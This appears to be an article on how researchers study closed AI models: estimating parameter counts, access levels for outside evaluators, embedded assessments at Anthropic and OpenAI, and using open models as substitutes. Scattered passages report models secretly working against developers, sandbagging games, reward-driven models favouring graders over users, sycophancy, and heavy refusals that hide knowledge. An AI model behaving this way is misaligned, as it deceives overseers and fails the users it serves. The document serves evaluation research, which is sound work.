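| GPT-5.4 | 111 | 163 | 1,100 (334 to 3,400) |

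Li's estimates are all larger than Nikolić's lower bounds, so the two don't conflict. But the two methods give different relative sizes. On Nikolić's curve, Claude Opus 4.6 is seven times the size of GPT-4.1, while Li's central estimate is smaller for Claude Opus 4.6 than for GPT-4.1.

One reason may be how the models behave when they don't know an answer. GPT-4.1 almost always guesses, whereas recent Claude models often decline to answer. Li's main results treat a wrong answer and a refusal alike, as zero. Li also tried subtracting points for wrong answers, which changed the estimates a great deal:

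| Points lost for a wrong answer | R² on open models | GPT-4.1 | Claude Opus 4.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.910 | 2.2 trillion | 0.54 trillion |
| 0.5 | 0.935 | 1.5 trillion | 0.92 trillion |
| 1 | 0.934 | 1.2 trillion | 1.2 trillion |
| 2 | 0.920 | 1.3 trillion | 1.5 trillion |

GPT-4.1 is four times as large as Claude Opus 4.7 in the first row and slightly smaller in the last. All four scoring rules fit the open models about equally well, so the calibration gives little reason to prefer one.

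An earlier version of the paper put GPT-5.5 at 9.7 trillion weights. *Sanity-checking Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026), a re-analysis on the forum LessWrong, traced much of this figure to a scoring rule. Wrong answers lost points, but no tier's score could fall below zero, contrary to the paper's text. This mostly helped small models, which guess a lot, so scores rose less steeply with size and the estimates for the highest-scoring models were inflated. Removing the rule and 131 doubtful questions lowered the estimate for GPT-5.5 to about 1.5 trillion, with a 90% interval from 256 billion to 8.3 trillion. Li replied that the method "cannot reliably estimate the parameter counts of closed-source models" and later revised the paper, which now gives 4.7 trillion.

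### Shared mistakes as a sign of shared weights

Li also used the obscure questions to test whether two versions of a closed model share weights. Models with different weights may both answer a question correctly because the fact is widely published, but they are unlikely to give the same wrong founding year for a museum. Li therefore counted how often two models gave the same answer to questions they both got wrong. GPT-5 and GPT-5 Pro did so 56% of the time, while the median for models from different companies was zero.

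From GPT-5 to GPT-5.4, each new release shared fewer than 10% of its wrong answers with the one before, which suggests that OpenAI changed the underlying model substantially each time. Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 shared 89%, which fits Anthropic's description of 4.1 as a post-training update. But that figure comes from only nine questions, and a high overlap doesn't prove that two models share weights. GPT-5 and xAI's Grok-4 gave the same wrong answer to 38% of 21 questions, although they come from different companies. They may have learned the same errors from similar data.

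### Whether closed models resemble the calibration models

Leaving out one open model at a time and predicting its size from the others measures how accurate the estimates are for open models. That accuracy may not hold for a closed model, which may differ from all of them in its data, design or post-training.

A model remembers a text better the more often the text appears in its training data. If a developer trained its models on extra copies of classic books, Nikolić's curve would overestimate the models' size. Nikolić checked for differences in training data by ranking the 37 texts by how well each model recalled them. The rankings were very similar, with an average correlation of 0.91 between models. But doubling the copies of every classic could leave a model's ranking unchanged, so this check would miss the difference that matters most. Similarly, if a developer removed trivia from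 its training data to make room for mathematics, its models would look smaller than they are on Li's test.

Models also vary in *sparsity*, the share of weights they leave unused for each token. Kimi K2.5 and MiMo-V2-Pro are both mixture-of-experts models with about 1 trillion weights, but Nikolić's curve puts them at 667 billion and 198 billion. Li included 41 mixture-of-experts models in the calibration and found that total size predicted their recall better than the number of weights used per token did, with an R² of 0.67 against 0.41. But only two of the calibration models had more than about a trillion weights, so the estimates for the largest closed models extrapolate beyond nearly all the data.

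Post-training can hide a model's knowledge. Li's estimate falls from 892 billion weights for Claude Opus 4.5 to 236 billion for Opus 4.8, a drop Li attributes to more frequent refusals, not to a smaller model. Claude Sonnet 4 refused 85% of the questions on one of the harder tiers, compared with 15% for its predecessor, Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Li therefore treats the estimates for models that often refuse as lower bounds. Nikolić's method doesn't work on some recent models, including Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6 Astra, because their reasoning can't be switched off. The method requires this because a model that reasons first might improve its guesses.

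A large closed model with a confirmed parameter count would be a better test of either method than another open model. So far, the only figures in these studies that a developer has confirmed are the widths Carlini and colleagues measured.

### What a model's size would explain

A reliable parameter count would help researchers interpret comparisons between models. If a closed model beats an open one of the same size, its developer probably has better data or training methods. If the closed model is ten times as large, size alone may account for the advantage. But the interval for GPT-5.5 runs from 1.5 to 15.1 trillion weights, so researchers often can't tell these cases apart using current estimates.

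Size also predicts some abilities much better than others. Li compared 30 open models on GPQA Diamond, a hard set of science questions. Size explained 52% of the variation in their scores, but 90% of the variation in their recall of obscure facts. Among models of the same size, GPQA scores rose by about 2 percentage points with each later month of release, while factual recall hardly changed. A parameter count is therefore a poor guide to how well a model reasons unless the release date is also known.

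Size may explain very little about behaviours such as refusal and sycophancy. A base model and its instruct version usually have the same number of weights, but they can differ greatly in how often they agree with a user's opinion.

Size estimates can also lead to circular reasoning. Li infers size from how many facts a model recalls, so a researcher cannot use that estimate to explain why GPT-5.5 knows more obscure facts than GPT-5.4. The estimate is only the same test score converted into a size. An estimate from width and timing would avoid this problem because it does not depend on what the model knows.

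## Special access to closed models, and open models as substitutes

Researchers who need more than a chat API offers can ask the developer for special access, usually on the developer's conditions. This gives them evidence about the closed model itself, but few other people can check it. They can instead run the experiment on an open-weight model, where anyone can check the result, but then they have to argue that it also applies to the closed model.

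### Structured access

*Structured access* lets people use an AI system under controls, while preventing them from misusing it or bypassing the controls by modifying or copying it. An ordinary chat API is a simple form of structured access. In *Structured Access for Third-Party Research on Frontier AI Models*, Bucknall and Trager (2023) asked what further access researchers need, so that companies could grant each project only the minimum it requires. They divided access into five kinds: sampling text, fine-tuning the model, inspecting its internals, modifying its internals, and getting background material such as training data or earlier checkpoints.

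Their review of published research and their interviews with AI researchers showed that access influences what people choose to study. Some had dropped projects on behaviour that appears only in the most capable systems. Others could show that a model had an ability but could not explain why, because they knew too little about its training. People who evaluate models were less restricted, since most of their tests need only text sampled from a model, preferably one they have fine-tuned a little.

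Bucknall and Trager proposed that companies build a "research API" for trusted researchers. The public APIs of late 2026 provide little of what they asked for:

| Proposed in 2023 | Public APIs of leading closed models in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| Information about the model's identity, size and training | Dated snapshots for some models; size and training data mostly secret |
| Logits and a choice of sampling methods | No control of temperature on GPT-6 Astra, Claude Fable 5.2 or Gemini 3.6 Flash; no log-probabilities from GPT-6 models while they reason |
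| Versions that stay available after newer releases | Retirement on the provider's schedule, after about 17 months for one GPT-5.1 snapshot |
| Families of models that differ in one respect, such as fine-tuning | Usually only the finished assistant |

Researchers have less control over sampling than they had in 2023. Developers have commercial and security reasons for restricting it, so a research API would probably have to be a separate service with its own rules.

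### Access levels for outside evaluators

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for outside evaluators to have "appropriate" access but doesn't define it. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, proposed three levels that could fill this gap. Each level combines a kind of access to the model with an amount of information about it:

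| | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access to the model | Black-box | Grey-box | White-box |
| Examples of such access | A version without safety training; full written reasoning; safety classifiers switched off | Log-probabilities; a view of activations; fine-tuning on the evaluator's own data | Gradients; changes to activations; fine-tuning towards a goal the evaluator defines |
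| Information | Minimal, such as the system prompt and a list of safeguards | Substantial, such as the methods behind the company's own tests | Comprehensive, such as full internal test reports and the make-up of the training data |
| Suggested use | Minor updates and low-risk models | Large gains in capability | Step changes in capability, or releases that depend on the result |

Even the black-box examples go well beyond what customers get. When the service refused 30 of 100 requests, outsiders could not tell which refusals came from the model and which from the filter. An evaluator who can switch the filter off can send the same 100 requests and count the model's own refusals. The evaluator could then use a version without safety training, known as a *helpful-only* model, to test whether the model could have done what it refused to do.

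Charnock and colleagues count fine-tuning on custom data as grey-box access, while Casper and colleagues listed fine-tuning under white-box access. A company that reports giving evaluators "grey-box access" may or may not, therefore, have let them fine-tune the model.

Charnock and colleagues treat evaluation time separately. The code of practice suggests at least 20 business days for most evaluations, but outside evaluators of Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had about a week. That is enough to run existing tests, but rarely enough to design new ones or repeat those that failed. In the sandbagging games, the blue team misjudged the model called Oak after running out of time to try fine-tuning on cybersecurity tasks. During a longer evaluation, though, the developer may keep changing the model and release a different version from the one the evaluators tested.

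The levels are based on existing literature, company practice and discussions with experts. Nobody has tested whether evaluators at Level 3 find more problems than evaluators at Level 1. White-box tools often failed to help in AuditBench, so Level 3 evaluators may not find more, although they could also use everything available at the lower levels.

### METR's access at Anthropic

Outside evaluators have usually tested a model shortly before its release. Since GPT-4, OpenAI has also let some of them test earlier checkpoints, according to its *Strengthening safety with external testing*. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of the final checkpoint come too late for some failures, because a model can do damage while the company is using it internally, long before release. Many risks also depend as much on the company's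 monitoring and procedures as on the model, so even full access to the finished weights would not reveal them.

*Embedded evaluators* work inside the company. In October 2026, Anthropic announced "employee-like access" for a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models (*An update on independent evaluators*, 2026). Six METR employees have company equipment, desks in Anthropic's offices and access to internal tools, according to EconoTimes (*Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools*, 2026). Anthropic cannot veto their reports, but it can require them to remove certain sensitive information (Boero, *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, 2026).

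These terms are better for METR than its earlier ones. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* under an older agreement that let Anthropic block its publication or redact any part of it. Anthropic did neither, but the three METR researchers had only the company's internal report to work from.

The first results of the closer access appeared on 5 November in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which examined how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR could publish its main conclusions about risk freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold confidential information that could help other AI developers move faster. METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic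 had redacted evidence and whether its findings depended on that evidence, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

On the same day, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the models Anthropic had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe. But METR thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the early warning threshold for automated research. People who read only Anthropic's report would not have known that well-informed outsiders held this view, and they still can't judge who is right. METR acknowledges that much of the redacted evidence has several plausible interpretations, so another team with the same access might have reached a different conclusion.

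### OpenAI's four assessors

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November 2026, names four organisations that will work inside the company. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes OpenAI's description of their projects, and two of the four have published terms of their own:

| Assessor | Subject | Access and duration |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would notice | Six staff for four months; selected models, checkpoints, training data and monitoring records |
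| Goodfire | Problems that show up in a model's internals during training | Model internals |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far | Checkpoints, transcripts from training and tests, and monitoring records from that run |
| Transluce | The quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks from early December; a handful of models with their full reasoning, and selected internal tests |

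Special access lets assessors read the model's full reasoning, while API customers see only summaries. Assessors can compare this reasoning with what the model did and look for actions that the reasoning leaves out.

OpenAI can ask the assessors to delay publication and to redact confidential information. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* that the company had already listed time to fix problems before publication among its principles for outside assessors in September. A delay makes sense if a report describes a way round a safeguard that is still in use. Apollo Research's terms, which Mowshowitz also quotes, let OpenAI request the removal of evidence behind a conclusion, but not simply because the finding is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently.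 If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can disclose the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions.

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a stricter limit. Transluce's staff will study at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but they may publish results only about released models. The complete report will go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. If the internal model behaved worse than the released ones, Transluce would report this to the committee but could not publish it. OpenAI also decides whether to grant further access, though Transluce will publish its requests and OpenAI's refusals.

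OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised "employee-like access" in September, but Transluce writes that its access is "not comparable" to an employee's. Critics told NPR that the programme falls far short of the promise (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, said that only two of the assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for such assessments and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors over time. It added that assessors can ask to speak to employees who are not on the approved list.

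Transluce will have what Charnock and colleagues class as black-box access to the models, but it will also see internal tests and transcripts, which go beyond the minimal information of their Level 1, and its six weeks of access are longer than 20 business days. Transluce is asking whether OpenAI's own tests are good enough, and the transcripts may well be more useful for that than activations.

### Confidentiality, independence and replication

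Developers have real reasons to limit access. Anthropic argues that some safety-relevant information could help malicious actors, and that other details, such as its computing resources and training methods, are commercially sensitive. Charnock and colleagues add that an evaluator could use a helpful-only model to plan a cyberattack, or leak the fine-tuning data that defeated a safeguard. Even log-probabilities can reveal part of a closed model's architecture, since researchers have used them to measure model width. An evaluator who works with several companies might also unintentionally carry know-how from one to another. METR now faces this risk because it works with both Anthropic and OpenAI.

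Developers can reduce most of these risks. They can keep the weights on their own servers and let evaluators run experiments through a special API. They can also issue temporary accounts, log what evaluators do, and show the most sensitive documents only in a supervised room. Charnock and colleagues think such measures, many of them routine in other industries, can probably keep the risks acceptable, although they take staff time. Some newer techniques for running experiments on a model without exposing it are still too slow or cumbersome for large-scale use.

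These measures protect the developer's secrets but don't make the evaluators independent of it. OpenAI has to approve each member of Transluce's team, although the stated grounds are security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. Funding is less of a threat to independence in these two cases. METR accepts no payment for its risk assessments, according to its *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*, though companies have given it access and free use of their models. Transluce takes no payment from OpenAI for the pilot beyond computing costs, equipment and workspace. Larger programmes may need another arrangement. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) describes a partnership with a consulting company in which each side expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years. It also acknowledges that there is no settled system for funding independent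 evaluation.

Replicating an embedded assessment is harder still, because a second team needs the company to let it in too and to still have the same checkpoint, monitoring records and test software. EconoTimes reports that Irene Solaiman, head of policy at Hugging Face, said of METR's arrangement that repeatable tests matter alongside access.

Having one evaluator study several companies helps a little. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' full reasoning. Readers can't repeat the work, but they can compare conclusions that one team reached in a single exercise.

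### Terms of service

Most researchers have no special agreement and use the public API under its standard terms. Abraham and Bucknall found that six of the nine developers they examined have terms that could discourage independent testing. Cohere's terms are the most explicit and ban using the service for "benchmarking or competitive purposes". OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Mistral and xAI have broader rules against using their services to build or support competing products.

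It is unclear whether these broader rules cover an academic who publishes a table of error rates. In July 2025 Anthropic cut off OpenAI's access to its API under such a rule, and press reports listed benchmarking among Anthropic's concerns. The case shows that developers enforce these clauses, but OpenAI is a direct competitor, and developers may not treat a university the same way. The uncertainty could still deter a researcher without a legal department, especially one who plans to publish an unflattering result.

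Cohere has the clearest ban on benchmarking, even though it also has the highest percentage score for disclosure in Abraham and Bucknall's study. Researchers can't always avoid such bans by using a hosting company, since Together AI also prohibits benchmarking on its service. Abraham and Bucknall propose a legal safe harbour for testing in good faith. To qualify, researchers might have to publish their methods, have no commercial purpose and notify the provider within a set period.

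### Studying an open model instead

An open-weight model removes most of these difficulties. METR lists its assessments of DeepSeek-V3, DeepSeek-R1 and later DeepSeek and Qwen models as having "no company involvement", and describes those of GPT-5 and Claude 3.7 as partnerships. Anyone with the same weights and a record of the settings can repeat an experiment, and the developer cannot withdraw a model that a laboratory has already downloaded.

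Large open models still need expensive hardware. The National Deep Inference Fabric runs open-weight models on shared computers and gives researchers remote access to their internal states, so a laboratory can study activations in a model far too large for its own machines. This resembles what Casper and colleagues called de facto white-box access, since the researcher works with the internals while the weights stay on someone else's server. A developer could in principle offer the same service for a closed model, with tighter controls on what leaves the server.

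An open model's value as a substitute depends partly on how far it lags behind the leading models. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* reported that when DeepSeek released V4 in April 2026, it estimated that the model was three to six months behind. This is the developer's own figure, and a single figure for overall performance can hide much larger gaps on particular tasks. If a behaviour appears only above some level of capability, a lag of a few months means that researchers using open models can't study it until a few months after it appears in a publicly available closed model. The delay is longer still if the behaviour first appeared in a company's internal models.

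In practice the lag is often much longer, because researchers don't always use the newest open model. AuditBench and the final sandbagging game both used Llama 3.3 70B Instruct, which Meta released in December 2024.

### When a finding carries over

Whether a result from open models also holds for a closed one depends on why it holds. The method for measuring hidden width relies on how a language model computes its logits, so it should work on any model of that design whose API returns enough information. It worked on OpenAI's closed models, and OpenAI confirmed the results.

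Estimates of parameter counts from factual recall are less well supported, because they depend on a pattern among open models that closed models may not follow.

Findings about behaviour can reverse even among open models. On grammar, reading token probabilities worked better than asking the model in smaller models, but worse in the largest ones. A researcher who tested only small models and assumed that a large closed model would behave the same way would probably be wrong about which method works better. But the truthful examples that made censored Qwen models more honest also worked on much larger models. Researchers can try this method directly on a closed model because it needs only a conversation.

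Findings about what causes a behaviour are harder to carry over from open models to closed ones than findings about the behaviour itself. Reinforcement learning made Olmo 3 agree more with users' opinions, but the last step of SmolLM3's post-training had no such effect. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes earlier joint work with OpenAI in which, as reinforcement learning went on, models increasingly put the preferences of whatever was grading them ahead of users' instructions. This looks a little like the result for Olmo 3, although pleasing a grader is not the same as agreeing with a user. Nobody could have known from the open models alone whether OpenAI's would resemble Olmo 3 or SmolLM3, so Apollo and OpenAI had to study how OpenAI's models changed during training.

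Testing several open models helps, but less than one might expect. If a finding holds in five randomly chosen model families, it could still hold in as few as 55% of all families, since at that rate five random families would all show it about 5% of the time (0.55⁵ ≈ 0.05). A leading closed model is also not a random draw from the open ones. It is probably larger than most of them, its post-training is secret, and it runs behind filters and a system prompt. An effect that grows with size in all five families would be better evidence than one that appears in five small models.

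The best evidence that a behaviour carries over comes from using open models to make a prediction and then testing it on the closed one. For example, open models shift towards B when they are given a claim such as "I think the answer is B", and they shift more when the claim comes from a professor. A researcher can ask a closed model the same questions without the claim, with it, and with it coming from a professor, and count how often the answer changes. If the professor's claim changes more answers there too, the behaviour has carried over, at least in that service and on that date.

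An explanation found in an open model may not hold for a closed model that behaves the same way. Work on Llama 3.1 8B traced agreement with users partly to particular attention heads, but a closed model could agree just as often for other reasons, such as a line in its system prompt. To test the explanation, researchers would have to look for similar heads in the closed model, switch them off and see whether it agreed less. They would need to be able to change activations, which Charnock and colleagues place at Level 3. Goodfire seems the best placed of OpenAI's four assessors to try this, because its project is to analyse model internals.
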